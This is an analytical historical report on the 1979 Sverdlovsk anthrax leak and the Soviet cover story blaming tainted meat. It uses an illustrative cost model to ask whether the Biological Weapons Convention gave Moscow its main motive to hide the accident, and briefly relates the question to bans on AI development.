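# Illegality as a motive for states to hide accidents, from Sverdlovsk to AI bans

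## The Sverdlovsk anthrax release and the ban on biological weapons

In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk (now Ekaterinburg), a Soviet city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 km east of Moscow, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and that remained the official account until 1992, when Russian president Boris Yeltsin said that military work had caused the outbreak.

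The facility belonged to a program that violated the Soviet Union's commitments under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty signed in 1972 that forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. An honest account of the accident could have led other governments to the program. The case therefore raises the worry that banning an activity gives those who continue it an extra reason to hide accidents. The same reasoning would apply to a ban on some kinds of AI development. How strongly Sverdlovsk supports this worry depends on why Moscow lied, because concern for prestige, military secrecy and officials' fear of blame could each have led to the same lie.

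### Inhaled and intestinal anthrax

The bacterium *Bacillus anthracis* causes anthrax, chiefly in livestock and wild grazing animals. It persists in soil as a spore, a dormant cell that revives and multiplies inside a body. According to *Clinical Overview of Anthrax*, a guide for doctors from the US public health agency CDC, the illness depends on where the spores enter. Spores in a cut cause a skin sore, and almost every patient who takes the right antibiotics recovers. Spores eaten in undercooked meat from an infected animal infect the throat, stomach and intestines, and more than half of these patients die without treatment. Inhaled spores cause the deadliest form, which starts in the lymph nodes of the chest and kills almost everyone who goes untreated and nearly half of patients even under aggressive care. People do not pass anthrax to one another, so each victim of an outbreak must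 have been exposed to the spores directly.

Moscow's cover story depended on the difference between eating anthrax spores and breathing them in. Intestinal anthrax can have an innocent cause, such as the sale of meat from a sick animal. This was believable around Sverdlovsk, where livestock had carried the disease since before the 1917 revolution. Workers in wool mills and tanneries sometimes inhale spores from hides, but dozens of inhalation cases among ceramics workers, welders and pensioners in one part of a city would point to a cloud of spores. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), the main scientific study of the event, gives the figures that Soviet physicians presented in 1988: 79 intestinal cases (64 of them fatal), 17 skin cases and no inhalation cases.

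### The release

Compound 19, the base that housed the microbiology facility, stood in the south of the city and had apartment houses for about 5,000 people. Just south of it was Compound 32, an army base with about 10,000 residents. Farther south was a neighborhood of small private houses, followed by a ceramics factory with about 1,500 daytime workers.

Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, a collection of declassified American documents with commentary, report that the release occurred because staff failed to replace a filter in a vent serving the anthrax production plant. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, add that someone had removed a clogged filter and the machines then ran for several hours without one. This account comes from people involved in the Soviet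 program who spoke about it years later. Moscow has not opened the records that could confirm it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, noted that all documents on the offensive program from that period were still classified.

The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax only on 11 April, so for a week doctors treated patients without knowing what the disease was. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell local health authorities what they were facing, and doctors might have saved more lives if they had known. Around 10 April a regional commission that included the Soviet deputy health minister took charge. Medical teams went from house to house with antibiotics, fire brigades washed walls and trees, police shot stray dogs, and clinics vaccinated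 about 80 percent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. Meselson and colleagues found that soldiers took little or no part in the medical work. CIA analysts had believed around 1980 that the military handled nearly all of it, and had counted this as evidence of a weapons accident.

Meanwhile, newspapers and posters warned residents against uninspected meat, and officials at highway checkpoints burned such meat from vehicles coming in from the south. The meat explanation was therefore circulating in the city months before any foreign government asked about the outbreak. Some who spread it may well have believed it, because animals south of the city were dying of anthrax. Local medical officials later told Meselson's team that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records.

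### How Meselson's team traced the source

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime supporter of a ban on biological weapons, at first doubted the American accusation. The CIA had asked him to examine its evidence, and it did not convince him. Wampler and Blanton recount that he called the meat explanation "completely plausible" in 1988 and told a Senate hearing the next year that the evidence supported it. He later reversed his view, which makes his eventual verdict harder to dismiss as Cold War partisanship. His team got into Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union had dissolved, in June 1992 and again in August 1993.

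With the hospital records gone, the team had to rebuild the list of victims. It started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate families. The researchers checked the names against gravestones, surviving hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. Interviewers under the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin then visited relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, along with nine survivors or their families, to learn where each person had worked and been before falling ill.

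The team knew where 66 of the patients lived and worked. It mapped them by where they probably were during the day in the first week of April, and 57 fell within a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from the military facility to the southern city limit. Three of the other nine lived in the strip, and three more had jobs, such as truck driving, that might have taken them there.

Five patients who were army reservists helped to fix the date of the release. They lived and worked elsewhere in the city but had attended daytime classes at Compound 32 that began on the morning of Monday 2 April, so they must have breathed in the spores during the day that week. Wind records from the city's airport narrowed the date to 2 April. The strip runs from north-northwest to south-southeast, and the wind blew along that line from 4 in the morning until 7 in the evening that day, but at no other time between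 the reservists' arrival and the first recorded illness. During the rest of April, fewer than 2 percent of readings showed such a wind.

Livestock died of anthrax in six villages, all on the extended axis of the strip, as far out as 50 km. The first two sheep in Abramovo died on 5 April, a day after the first recorded patient in the city fell ill. Soviet officials had presented the animal deaths as the source of the human ones, but near-simultaneous illness along a single wind line fits a common cloud much better. The team found a reference to a sheep slaughtered in another of the villages on 28 March, before the release, but no documented diagnosis of anthrax in livestock from before 5 April.

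Autopsies provided independent evidence. Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues reviewed them in *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (1993) and consistently found bleeding and dead tissue in the chest lymph nodes that drain the lungs, which is diagnostic of inhaled anthrax. Abramova and Grinberg were Russian pathologists who had performed autopsies during the epidemic.

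A single airborne release can explain why people kept falling ill for nearly six weeks, because older experiments on monkeys showed that anthrax spores can stay viable in the lungs for many weeks. The length of the outbreak had long seemed to count against such a release, since the usual estimate of the incubation period for inhaled anthrax was 2 to 6 days. American analysts had therefore supposed that the early victims inhaled spores and the later ones ate meat from contaminated cattle. If everyone inhaled spores on 2 April, the most common delay before a fatal illness began was 9 or 10 days, and the longest was 43.

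Russian officials have also objected that a leak at Compound 19 should have caused the most cases there, and one general claimed in 1998 that nobody on the base fell ill, but the compensation list includes five of its residents. Meselson's team held no interviews inside the compound, so its map is weakest near the source. The expectation that cases would concentrate there is also doubtful, because a cloud widens as it travels. By the team's calculation, the dose along the centerline fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 km downwind, while the total dose across the cloud's width fell only by a factor of 4. The researchers could not explain why they found no patient younger than 24. The amount of anthrax that escaped also remains in dispute, with estimates from a few milligrams to several kilograms.

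Meselson and colleagues counted 77 patients, of whom 66 died. To get the number of deaths, they started with the 68 names on the compensation list, removed three whose preserved tissue did not support the diagnosis, and added one unidentified man. Gravestones, autopsies and hospital lists yielded almost the same names, so the team thought the compensation list might cover most or all of the deaths. *The sepsis model*, a later medical paper on how inhaled anthrax kills, cites a higher estimate of about 250 cases and 100 deaths, and the first émigré reports gave a figure of a thousand dead. Nobody can settle the toll without the confiscated records. The number of survivors is the least certain figure, because the compensation list covered only the dead.

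### What the treaty forbids

The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*, it was the first multilateral agreement to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and 189 states now belong to it. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, along with the United States and Britain. Depositaries keep the treaty's official texts and receive the papers of states that join.

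The central promise is in Article I, where states undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins whose kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also renounce weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. The article does not list forbidden agents, so a laboratory may lawfully keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but the same bacterium becomes illegal when its type or quantity goes beyond what a peaceful purpose could justify. This exemption makes it hard for outsiders to tell defensive work from offensive work. Officials at the Sverdlovsk facility relied on this exemption when Russian journalists began asking questions in the early 1990s. They said that they had been developing an improved anthrax vaccine in 1979 and that they knew of no leak.

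Article V of the treaty obliges the parties to consult one another and cooperate on any problem in applying it. Article VI lets a state ask the UN Security Council to investigate an alleged breach, and commits every party to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Council. No government filed a formal complaint under Article VI until Russia did in 2022.

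The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the British draft provided for on-site verification and banned research, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped both provisions when they negotiated the final text. Nobody outside the Soviet state therefore had a right to enter Compound 19, and no article required Moscow to report an accident there.

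### The Soviet program

Soviet work on biological weapons began in 1928. President Nixon ended the American offensive program in November 1969. Leitenberg reports that the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of its own program at the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) was signed. Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the program with him, dates the decision only to between 1969 and 1971. The planners wanted to use new genetic engineering techniques to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war than any found in nature. The program became illegal in March 1975, when the BWC took effect.

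The Soviet program was also very large. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. They were spread across the ministries of defense, agriculture and health and a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants held in reserve could together have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives a similar total of five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover.

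Compound 19 belonged to the military side of the Soviet program. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected, described its anthrax work as industrial production, which would be hard to reconcile with the treaty's exemption for protective purposes. Outsiders know the program mostly through former Biopreparat staff like him, who did not have clearance for the highest decisions. Yeltsin publicly confirmed in 1992 that the program had violated the treaty. High officials under Vladimir Putin have since returned to calling it purely defensive.

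The main dates, most of them from Wampler and Blanton, are these:

- 2 April 1979: anthrax spores escape from Compound 19.
- October 1979 to early 1980: a Russian émigré paper in Frankfurt reports a germ accident, then names Sverdlovsk and anthrax.
- March 1980: Washington questions Moscow about the outbreak and rejects the answer, tainted meat.
- April 1988: Soviet physicians present the tainted-meat account at meetings in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge.
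- February and May 1992: Yeltsin admits the military cause, first to President George H. W. Bush and then in the Russian press.

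## What it means for illegality to be the main motive

The claim is that Moscow hid the cause of the 1979 outbreak mainly because an honest account would have exposed a breach of the BWC. Ken Alibek, a defector from Biopreparat, came close to making this claim. When an interviewer for PBS's *plague war* asked him why the Soviet Union had lied, he first said that it had signed a treaty promising not to do this kind of work. His second reason was how people would have reacted. They were scared even without knowing the cause, he said, and he found it hard to imagine the consequences if they had learned that a military facility had infected them through negligence.

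Alibek became Biopreparat's first deputy director only in 1988, so he was explaining a decision that other officials had made nine years earlier. Even if he was right on both counts, his answer does not show whether the treaty was decisive, because fear of the public reaction might have led those officials to tell the same lie without any treaty.

### Four acts that make up a cover-up

People tend to use the word "cover-up" for four things the Soviet state did about Sverdlovsk: it kept the weapons program secret, hid the accident, told a cover story and refused outside investigation. A state can have a different reason for each.

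The program was secret long before the BWC existed. Its founding decree of 1928 was secret. Ten years later, as Zilinskas recounts, Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said in a speech that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and bacteriological weapons against enemies who used them first. The Kremlin's civilian leaders considered this a gross indiscretion, because they wanted the world to believe that only ruthless capitalist states had such weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, then in force, banned the use of these weapons but let states own them. The BWC therefore cannot explain why the program was secret in the first place. It may have influenced how the program was hidden later. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, dates the building of Biopreparat, with its pretense of civilian research, to the mid-1970s, when the treaty took effect.

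Concealing an accident goes beyond keeping a program secret, because it means withholding or falsifying the fact, cause or scale of the accident. A state can do that only once somebody in charge knows what happened. In *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis*, Guillemin (2002) allows that the Soviet military may not have realized at first that it had caused a catastrophe. But laboratories had confirmed anthrax in animals south of the city by about 6 April, and an employee of Compound 19 fell ill on 7 April and died two days later. In her view, the military should have joined the public health response by then. Ignorance poorly explains its silence after that date.

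A cover story is riskier than silence, because others can disprove it. The Soviet press defended the tainted-meat account aggressively. Wampler and Blanton cite a March 1980 article from the state news agency Tass, "A Germ of Lying", which described the American accusation as part of a plan to spur the arms race and cast doubt on the BWC. How the story began is less clear. Guillemin writes that the military, "to protect its secrets", let health officials and residents proceed as if meat inspectors had made a mistake. On that reading, the military took advantage of other people's honest error, and the state turned it into a deliberate lie later, when foreign governments asked.

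*Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979*, an American memo from 1986, records that Moscow refused outside investigation for years despite "numerous demarches" (formal diplomatic approaches) from Washington. These refusals are weak evidence of motive because Sverdlovsk was a restricted military area closed to foreigners, so Moscow would have turned away most visitors even if nothing had leaked.

A state can do some of these things without the others. Moscow could have admitted a leak from vaccine research and still kept the offensive program secret and barred foreigners from the city. In the 1980s, some American scientists who doubted their government's accusation pointed out that defensive research, which the BWC allows, could also have released spores. The claim about illegality is most interesting as an explanation of why Moscow hid the accident and invented a cover story, because the program's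 secrecy and the closed city can both be explained without the BWC.

### The counterfactual test

Illegality can be called the main motive for hiding the accident if the Soviet state would have disclosed it had the program been lawful. This comparison keeps everything else the same, including the leak, the deaths, the officials and the rules on military secrets. If the state would have hidden the accident anyway, illegality was at most an additional reason. Courts apply a similar test in negligence cases, where a defendant is usually liable only if the damage would not have happened but for his carelessness.

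The way to isolate the effect of the ban is to imagine that it did not exist and that Compound 19 still produced anthrax for weapons. Imagining instead that the ban existed and Compound 19 did only permitted vaccine work would also make the program lawful, but it would change much more than the law. A vaccine laboratory would hold less anthrax and fewer military secrets, and would be less embarrassing to own. The two comparisons can therefore give different answers, since a government might readily admit a leak from such a laboratory and still hide one from a legal weapons plant.

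Even this version does not fully separate illegality from shame, because a treaty that bans a weapon also makes the weapon more shameful. Without the BWC, germ weapons would have carried somewhat less disgrace. The reaction to Voroshilov's speech shows that Soviet leaders found the subject embarrassing 34 years before anyone signed the BWC. Some of the embarrassment in 1979 therefore did not come from the treaty. The treaty probably added to it, but nobody can say how much.

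Governments sometimes hide outbreaks that involve no such violation. Guillemin describes how smallpox spread from Iran into Iraq in the early 1970s and the Iraqi government failed to report it. A Yugoslav pilgrim caught the disease in Baghdad in February 1972 and carried it home, where it infected 175 people and killed 35. The outbreak was natural, so Iraq was not protecting a forbidden program. The case shows that a government with nothing illegal to hide may still fail to report an outbreak, though it does not show that Moscow would have done the same.

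### Overdetermination

The counterfactual test works poorly when a state has several reasons to do the same thing and each would be enough alone, because removing any one of them would not change what the state does. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

Any of three other motives could also have been enough to keep Moscow silent about Sverdlovsk. The secrecy motive is the wish to hide an accident because the state keeps military matters secret, lawful or not. The prestige motive is the wish to avoid looking incompetent or dangerous. The domestic-blame motive is the wish of officials or agencies to escape blame from their superiors or the public. If military secrecy alone would have kept Moscow silent, removing the treaty would have changed nothing, so the treaty motive fails the test. But if the treaty alone would also have kept Moscow silent, military secrecy fails the test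 too. It would be odd to conclude that neither mattered.

If a case fails the test, the ban did not change the outcome in that case, which is useful to know for anyone deciding whether to ban something. A ban could still do harm elsewhere, because a state with weaker reasons for silence might have disclosed its accident if the ban had not given it more to lose.

Two motives may also each be too weak alone to make a state hide an accident, but strong enough together. Removing either one would then lead to disclosure, so both pass the test, and calling either the main motive would overstate its role.

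### A model of the choice

A simple model helps to distinguish these cases. It is original to this report, and its numbers are invented for illustration, so it does not measure what Soviet leaders believed. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) describes a similar choice that does not involve illegality. It notes that reporting an outbreak can lead other countries to restrict trade and travel, which discourages reporting, but can also bring vaccines and medical help. Economists have separately studied when offenders report their own violations.

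The model uses four costs:

- A is the cost of blame for the accident.
- V is the cost of an exposed violation.
- L is the added cost if others catch the state lying.
- M is the harm done because silence hampers the response.

It also uses three probabilities:

- p is the chance that outsiders discover an accident the state has hidden.
- r is the chance that this discovery then exposes the violation.
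- q is the chance that disclosure exposes the violation.

A state that discloses pays A for certain and risks V with probability q. Its expected cost is A + qV. A state that conceals pays M for certain, and if outsiders discover the accident it also pays A and L and risks V. Its expected cost is p(A + L + rV) + M. Disclosure is the cheaper choice when

A(1 − p) + V(q − pr) < pL + M.

The left side is what the state gains by keeping quiet. It escapes blame for the accident unless somebody finds out, and it changes the chance that the violation is discovered. The right side is the downside of keeping quiet, which is the risk that others expose the lie plus the damage to the response. Military secrecy has no separate variable. Secrets lost through disclosure would enter the sum in the same way as A, so a high value of A can represent them too.

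Sverdlovsk gives some idea of these quantities in practice. Guillemin found that 17 people died without hospital care even after the public health response had begun, and she wonders what they would have done if they had known they might have inhaled anthrax. Health workers gave antibiotics only to victims' households, when in her view everyone exposed to the cloud needed them. Those deaths belong to M, but they affect the decision only to the extent that the people making it care about them.

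Soviet leaders in April 1979 had some reason to think p was low. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, attributes the failure to detect the Soviet program partly to the treaty's reliance on self-reporting. According to Scientific American, Western analysts had noticed no sign that the Soviet Union was making material for bioweapons until news of the accident leaked that autumn. American intelligence already had satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring, but Wampler and Blanton report that analysts examined them more closely only as émigré accounts emerged. They then found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov.

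Discovering the accident did not immediately expose the violation either, which is why r is separate from p in the model. A CIA report of 15 October 1979 treated a biological warfare accident as one possible explanation of the rumors, but found too little evidence to attribute the alleged deaths to "unlawful storage of a BW agent".

### The model with numbers

Let A be 10, V 100, L 20 and M 5. Outsiders have a 30 percent chance of discovering a hidden accident (p = 0.3), discovery is certain to expose the violation (r = 1), and disclosure would very probably expose it too (q = 0.9). The left side is 7 + 60 = 67 and the right side is 6 + 5 = 11, so the state conceals. If the program is lawful, V is zero and the left side drops to 7, which is less than 11, so the state discloses. With these numbers, illegality passes the counterfactual test.

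The cost of blame might be 30 instead of 10 for a government that is very sensitive about its reputation or military secrets. With V at zero, the left side is then 21 and the right side is 11, so the state conceals an accident even in a lawful program.

| Program | A | V | Gain from silence (left side) | Cost of silence (right side) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal, moderate blame | 10 | 100 | 67 | 11 | Conceal |
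| Lawful, moderate blame | 10 | 0 | 7 | 11 | Disclose |
| Lawful, heavy blame | 30 | 0 | 21 | 11 | Conceal |
| Illegal, heavy blame | 30 | 100 | 81 | 11 | Conceal |

The bottom row is a case of overdetermination. Blame contributes 21 to the total of 81 and the violation contributes 60, and either alone exceeds 11. Because the violation is by far the larger of the two, the leaders of such a state might sincerely name the treaty as their chief reason, yet they would not have disclosed the accident even if the program had been lawful. A motive can therefore matter most to people without having changed what they did, which limits what even a candid confession from a Soviet decision-maker could prove.

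With moderate blame and the other numbers unchanged, a state with a lawful program discloses an accident once p, the chance of discovery, rises above about 17 percent. A state with an illegal program discloses only once p reaches about 73 percent. Illegality therefore changes the decision only when p is between these figures, since both states hide their accidents below that range and disclose them above it.

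Illegality can also encourage disclosure. V is multiplied by q − pr in the inequality, so the violation counts against disclosure only if q is greater than pr, meaning that disclosure is more likely than silence to expose it. Suppose the state can pass off its accident as a mishap in vaccine research, so that q falls to 0.2 while p stays at 0.3 and r at 1. The violation then contributes −10 to the left side, and the total is −3, so the state discloses. The violation is now a reason to disclose, because a prompt and partly true account is less likely to expose the program than silence is. A high chance of foreign discovery can have the same effect. The condition applies to any ban, including one on AI activities. For Sverdlovsk, the strength of the treaty motive depends on how much an admission would have revealed beyond what outsiders were likely to learn anyway.

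### What the model leaves out

The inequality describes one decision made soon after an accident. The Soviet government went on lying for more than a decade, and its reasons may have changed. Once a state has told a cover story, disclosure means confessing to the lie as well. For example, the lawful program with moderate blame would have disclosed the accident at the start. If it had concealed the accident instead, silence would cause no more deaths once the outbreak was over, so M would be zero. If confessing to the lie brings the same penalty as being exposed by others, disclosure would then carry a penalty of A + L, or 30, while continued silence would carry an expected penalty of 0.3 × 30, or 9. The state would keep lying, although it had never broken a treaty.

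According to Soviet papers that Hoffman obtained, the Foreign Ministry proposed in January 1990 to exchange some information with the United States about the outbreak. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict all the earlier Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. His objection concerned both the treaty breach and the record of denials. Because he made it nearly eleven years after the leak, it is better evidence of why the concealment continued than of why it began.

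A government that expects to report many accidents has an added reason to be honest, because lying about one could make its later reports less credible. *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic* (He, 2023) models a country that weighs the lives saved by reporting an outbreak against lost trade and travel. The country was more willing to report truthfully when it faced the choice repeatedly than when it faced it once. The model above covers a single decision, so L would have to include any lost credibility.

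The model also treats the state as a single person, but Soviet officials differed in what they knew and what they stood to lose. Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, and according to Wampler and Blanton he believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about the cause. Guillemin speculates that the city government might have insisted on closing the anthrax work if it had known the truth. For the managers of Compound 19, the harm from blame could have been 30 even if it was only 10 for the country as a whole, and they might then have hidden an accident that the national leadership would have preferred to admit. Defense Minister Ustinov's visit makes it hard to believe that Moscow remained ignorant for long, but different officials may have been responsible for the first days of silence and the later denials.

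### What each motive predicts

We can't observe what the Soviet Union would have done in 1979 without the treaty, so the evidence has to be indirect. Each motive, acting alone, would lead a state to behave somewhat differently. The most useful comparison is with accidents in lawful programs, because it comes closest to carrying out the counterfactual test. If the same state regularly hid those too, it probably did not need the treaty as a reason for secrecy.

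The other signs distinguish less clearly between motives. A state worried only about the treaty would mainly want to deceive foreign governments, but it might also keep local doctors ignorant because they could talk and word could spread abroad. News of Sverdlovsk did reach the West through émigrés. A state can also have several motives at once. The table below therefore gives tendencies that can make one explanation more or less likely.

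| Motive | Whom the state keeps in the dark | What it concedes first | Whether it hides accidents in lawful programs | What ends the concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Mainly foreign governments; people at home only as far as they might leak | The accident, with a lawful explanation such as vaccine work; the illegal purpose comes last | No, or much less often | Others prove the violation, or the state gives up the program and admits the breach |
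| Secrecy | Everyone without clearance, including local doctors and civilian officials | Facts that outsiders already have, such as the deaths; the site and its work come last | Yes, whenever the work is militarily sensitive | The state declassifies the work, or the military loses control of the information |
| Prestige | The public at home and abroad; senior officials may know everything | A smaller accident or a natural cause; incompetence comes last | Yes, when the accident is embarrassing | Denial becomes more embarrassing than the truth, or new leaders no longer identify with the old government |
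| Domestic blame | Superiors, rival agencies and the public at home; foreigners only incidentally | Mistakes by others, such as meat inspectors; the agency's own error comes last | Yes, when officials could face punishment | The officials responsible lose power or retire, or someone promises them immunity |

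## Whether admitting the accident would have exposed a violation, and at what price

The treaty gave Soviet officials a reason to hide the accident only if admitting it was likely to expose the weapons program and exposure was likely to harm the Soviet Union. Neither is obvious, because Moscow could have blamed a leak from lawful vaccine research. The credibility of that explanation would have depended largely on how much anthrax had escaped.

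### How much anthrax escaped

The live anthrax vaccine that clinics gave out in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 used a strain that, according to Meselson and colleagues, lacked the outer capsule that helps the bacterium survive inside a body. A factory could lawfully grow that strain in bulk, but a leak of it would not have killed dozens of people. Vaccine researchers need the deadly strain only in small amounts, to test whether the vaccine protects animals from infection. A leak of a gram of deadly spores could therefore be an accident in permitted research, but a leak of several kilograms could hardly be.

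Meselson's team estimated the amount released from deaths in the ceramics factory's pipe shop, 2.8 km downwind, where about 2 percent of the roughly 450 daytime workers died. The team then needed to decide what dose kills 2 percent of people. In the largest experiment on primates, with 1,236 monkeys, some animals were far more susceptible than others. If people vary as much, and if 8,000 spores kill half of them (the low end of a US Defense Department estimate), nine spores are enough to kill the most susceptible 2 percent. With that dose, a standard model of how wind spreads a plume gives a release of about 4 billion spores, which weigh a few milligrams. Other experimenters had found that 45,000 spores killed half of their monkeys. Using that figure, and assuming that everyone is equally susceptible, the estimate is 150 times larger, nearly a gram.

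American officials thought that thousands of times more had escaped. Wampler and Blanton describe an October 1981 memo, apparently from the US Army, that put the release at tens of kilograms. A 1986 report by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) put it at up to 10 kg of dry spores. William Patrick, who had researched biological weapons at Fort Detrick in Maryland for more than 30 years, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" when Meselson presented his figures. Analysts in Washington argued from earlier dispersal studies that pounds of anthrax must have escaped, and Ken Alibek's description of Compound 19 as an industrial production site supported their argument.

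Some of the high estimates of the amount released rested on weak evidence. The 1981 memo's estimate was meant to explain a large number of deaths, and a US Air Force summary from about a year earlier gave unofficial estimates of up to 2,000. Meselson's team later documented 66. A 10 kg cloud of fine particles is also hard to reconcile with the number of survivors. In the team's plume model, such a cloud would have put more than ten million spores into the lungs of each worker in the pipe shop. That is hundreds of times the dose that killed half of the hardier monkeys, yet about 98 percent of these workers survived. Kilograms could still have left the building if most of the powder clumped and fell nearby, because the model covers only particles small enough to stay in the air and reach the lungs.

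Meselson's estimate of the quantity released is compatible with either a weapons factory or a vaccine laboratory, because a plant that makes anthrax by the ton can lose a gram through a vent. His 1994 paper did not establish what work was done at Compound 19. A release of a gram left Moscow with a possible excuse, though a release of kilograms would have come close to proving a violation by itself.

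### The vaccine explanation that Moscow never used

Moscow did not use this excuse, even after some American scientists suggested it. The facility officials who spoke of vaccine work in the early 1990s came closest, but they did not admit a leak.

A leak from vaccine research would in some ways have been a better cover story than meat, because it would have fitted the damaged lungs, the wind and the locations of the victims, which eventually discredited the official account. But the meat story drew attention away from Compound 19. Foreigners who doubted it asked about cattle, butchers and autopsies. A vaccine story would have led skeptics to ask how much anthrax the laboratory held, what machines were running when the anthrax escaped, and why the army was doing such work in the middle of a city.

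American analysts already had an argument against the vaccine explanation. In a report of 3 March 1980, summarized by Wampler and Blanton, the DIA reasoned from the number of spores needed to infect people that the release had been significant. A significant release would have contradicted any claim that the work was for peaceful medical purposes. The argument looks weaker in light of Meselson's later calculation, but Soviet officials could not have counted on anyone making that calculation. At the end of March, the State Department proposed confidential talks between American and Soviet specialists in medicine, public health and veterinary science. In such talks, a Soviet delegation could have discussed the meat explanation at length without mentioning Compound 19.

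The model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how safe a partial admission had to be. A false claim of vaccine research is a lie, so if it fails, the state is penalized for the lie (L) as well as for the violation (V). The expected loss from a partial admission is therefore A + q(V + L), where A is the loss from blame for the accident and q is the chance that the admission exposes the program. With the earlier invented numbers, this is 10 + 120q. The expected loss from silence is 0.3 × (10 + 20 + 100) + 5, or 44, so the partial admission is better for the state only if q is below about 28 percent.

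That calculation assumes that anyone who discovers the accident also discovers the violation. If discovery has only an even chance of exposing the violation, the expected loss from silence is 29, and a partial admission has a smaller expected loss only if q is below about 16 percent. This second assumption is closer to what happened. Word of the accident reached the West within months, but outsiders argued for another twelve years about whether it showed a breach. Silence and the meat story protected the program fairly well even after the outbreak had become world news.

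The risk of a partial admission probably changed over time. Wampler and Blanton report that the Soviets had to stop making anthrax at Sverdlovsk after the accident and set up a replacement plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which could make an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days. Once production had moved, visitors to Compound 19 would have found less evidence of it, and the vaccine explanation would have been easier to defend. By March 1980, however, Soviet officials had committed themselves to blaming contaminated meat. They also had more to protect, because an investigation that started in Sverdlovsk might have led to Stepnogorsk.

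The Soviet Union could have admitted the leak without admitting a breach, contrary to what simple versions of the claim about illegality assume. But an admission would have invited questions about a building where close scrutiny would have revealed an illegal program. This was a real risk, and one that a state with a lawful vaccine laboratory would not have faced.

### The formal penalty for a breach

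Moscow had very little to fear from the BWC itself, because the treaty had no inspectors and the Soviet Union could veto action in the Security Council. Around 1982, American officials wrote a secret 15-page legal memo on what would count as a violation and how to bring formal charges against Moscow before international bodies. The United States never filed a complaint, although the Reagan administration was convinced of Soviet guilt and eager to publicize it.

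Russia did file one in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine. That November, the Security Council rejected Russia's resolution to set up an investigating commission, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's report *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*. Efforts to strengthen the treaty have also made little progress. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that procedural deadlock dominated the 2025 meetings, even as the treaty's fiftieth anniversary confirmed how strongly states reject biological weapons.

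That rejection could lead to a political penalty. *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, a 2026 analysis from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, argues that the treaty stigmatized biological weapons so strongly that no state can openly declare a program. But the analysis describes the present, and the stigma may have been weaker when the spores escaped, because the treaty had been in force for only four years.

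### The political stakes in 1979 and 1980

The accident happened eleven weeks before Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons, on 18 June 1979. The treaty then needed the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, and its opponents argued that the United States could not be sure of catching Soviet cheating. An admission that Moscow had been breaking another arms control treaty since 1975 would have strengthened their case. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* notes that progress on nuclear agreements in those years depended on the general state of US-Soviet relations. Soviet leaders therefore had a good deal to lose by admitting the violation that spring or summer.

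By the time Washington asked about Sverdlovsk, the Soviet Union had already lost much of what an admission could have put at risk diplomatically. Its troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and in January Carter asked the Senate to delay considering SALT II. SALT II can help explain why Moscow said nothing in 1979, but it is a poor explanation for the lie of March 1980. The remaining diplomatic risk was at the BWC's first review conference, which met in Geneva that month. A confession there would have humiliated the Soviet Union, one of the convention's depositaries, and might have strengthened calls for inspections.

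The Carter administration's response was fairly restrained. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79*, the administration said publicly that the cause was "inadvertent exposure" to some lethal biological agent. In private it asked for the talks between specialists and denied that it was using the affair to undermine disarmament. When the Soviet answers were unsatisfactory, it sought joint consultations with Britain in August. The issue also became a domestic one. On 30 June 1980 Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman, accused the Soviets of a cover-up, and on 9 July he accused the Carter administration of playing politics with anthrax.

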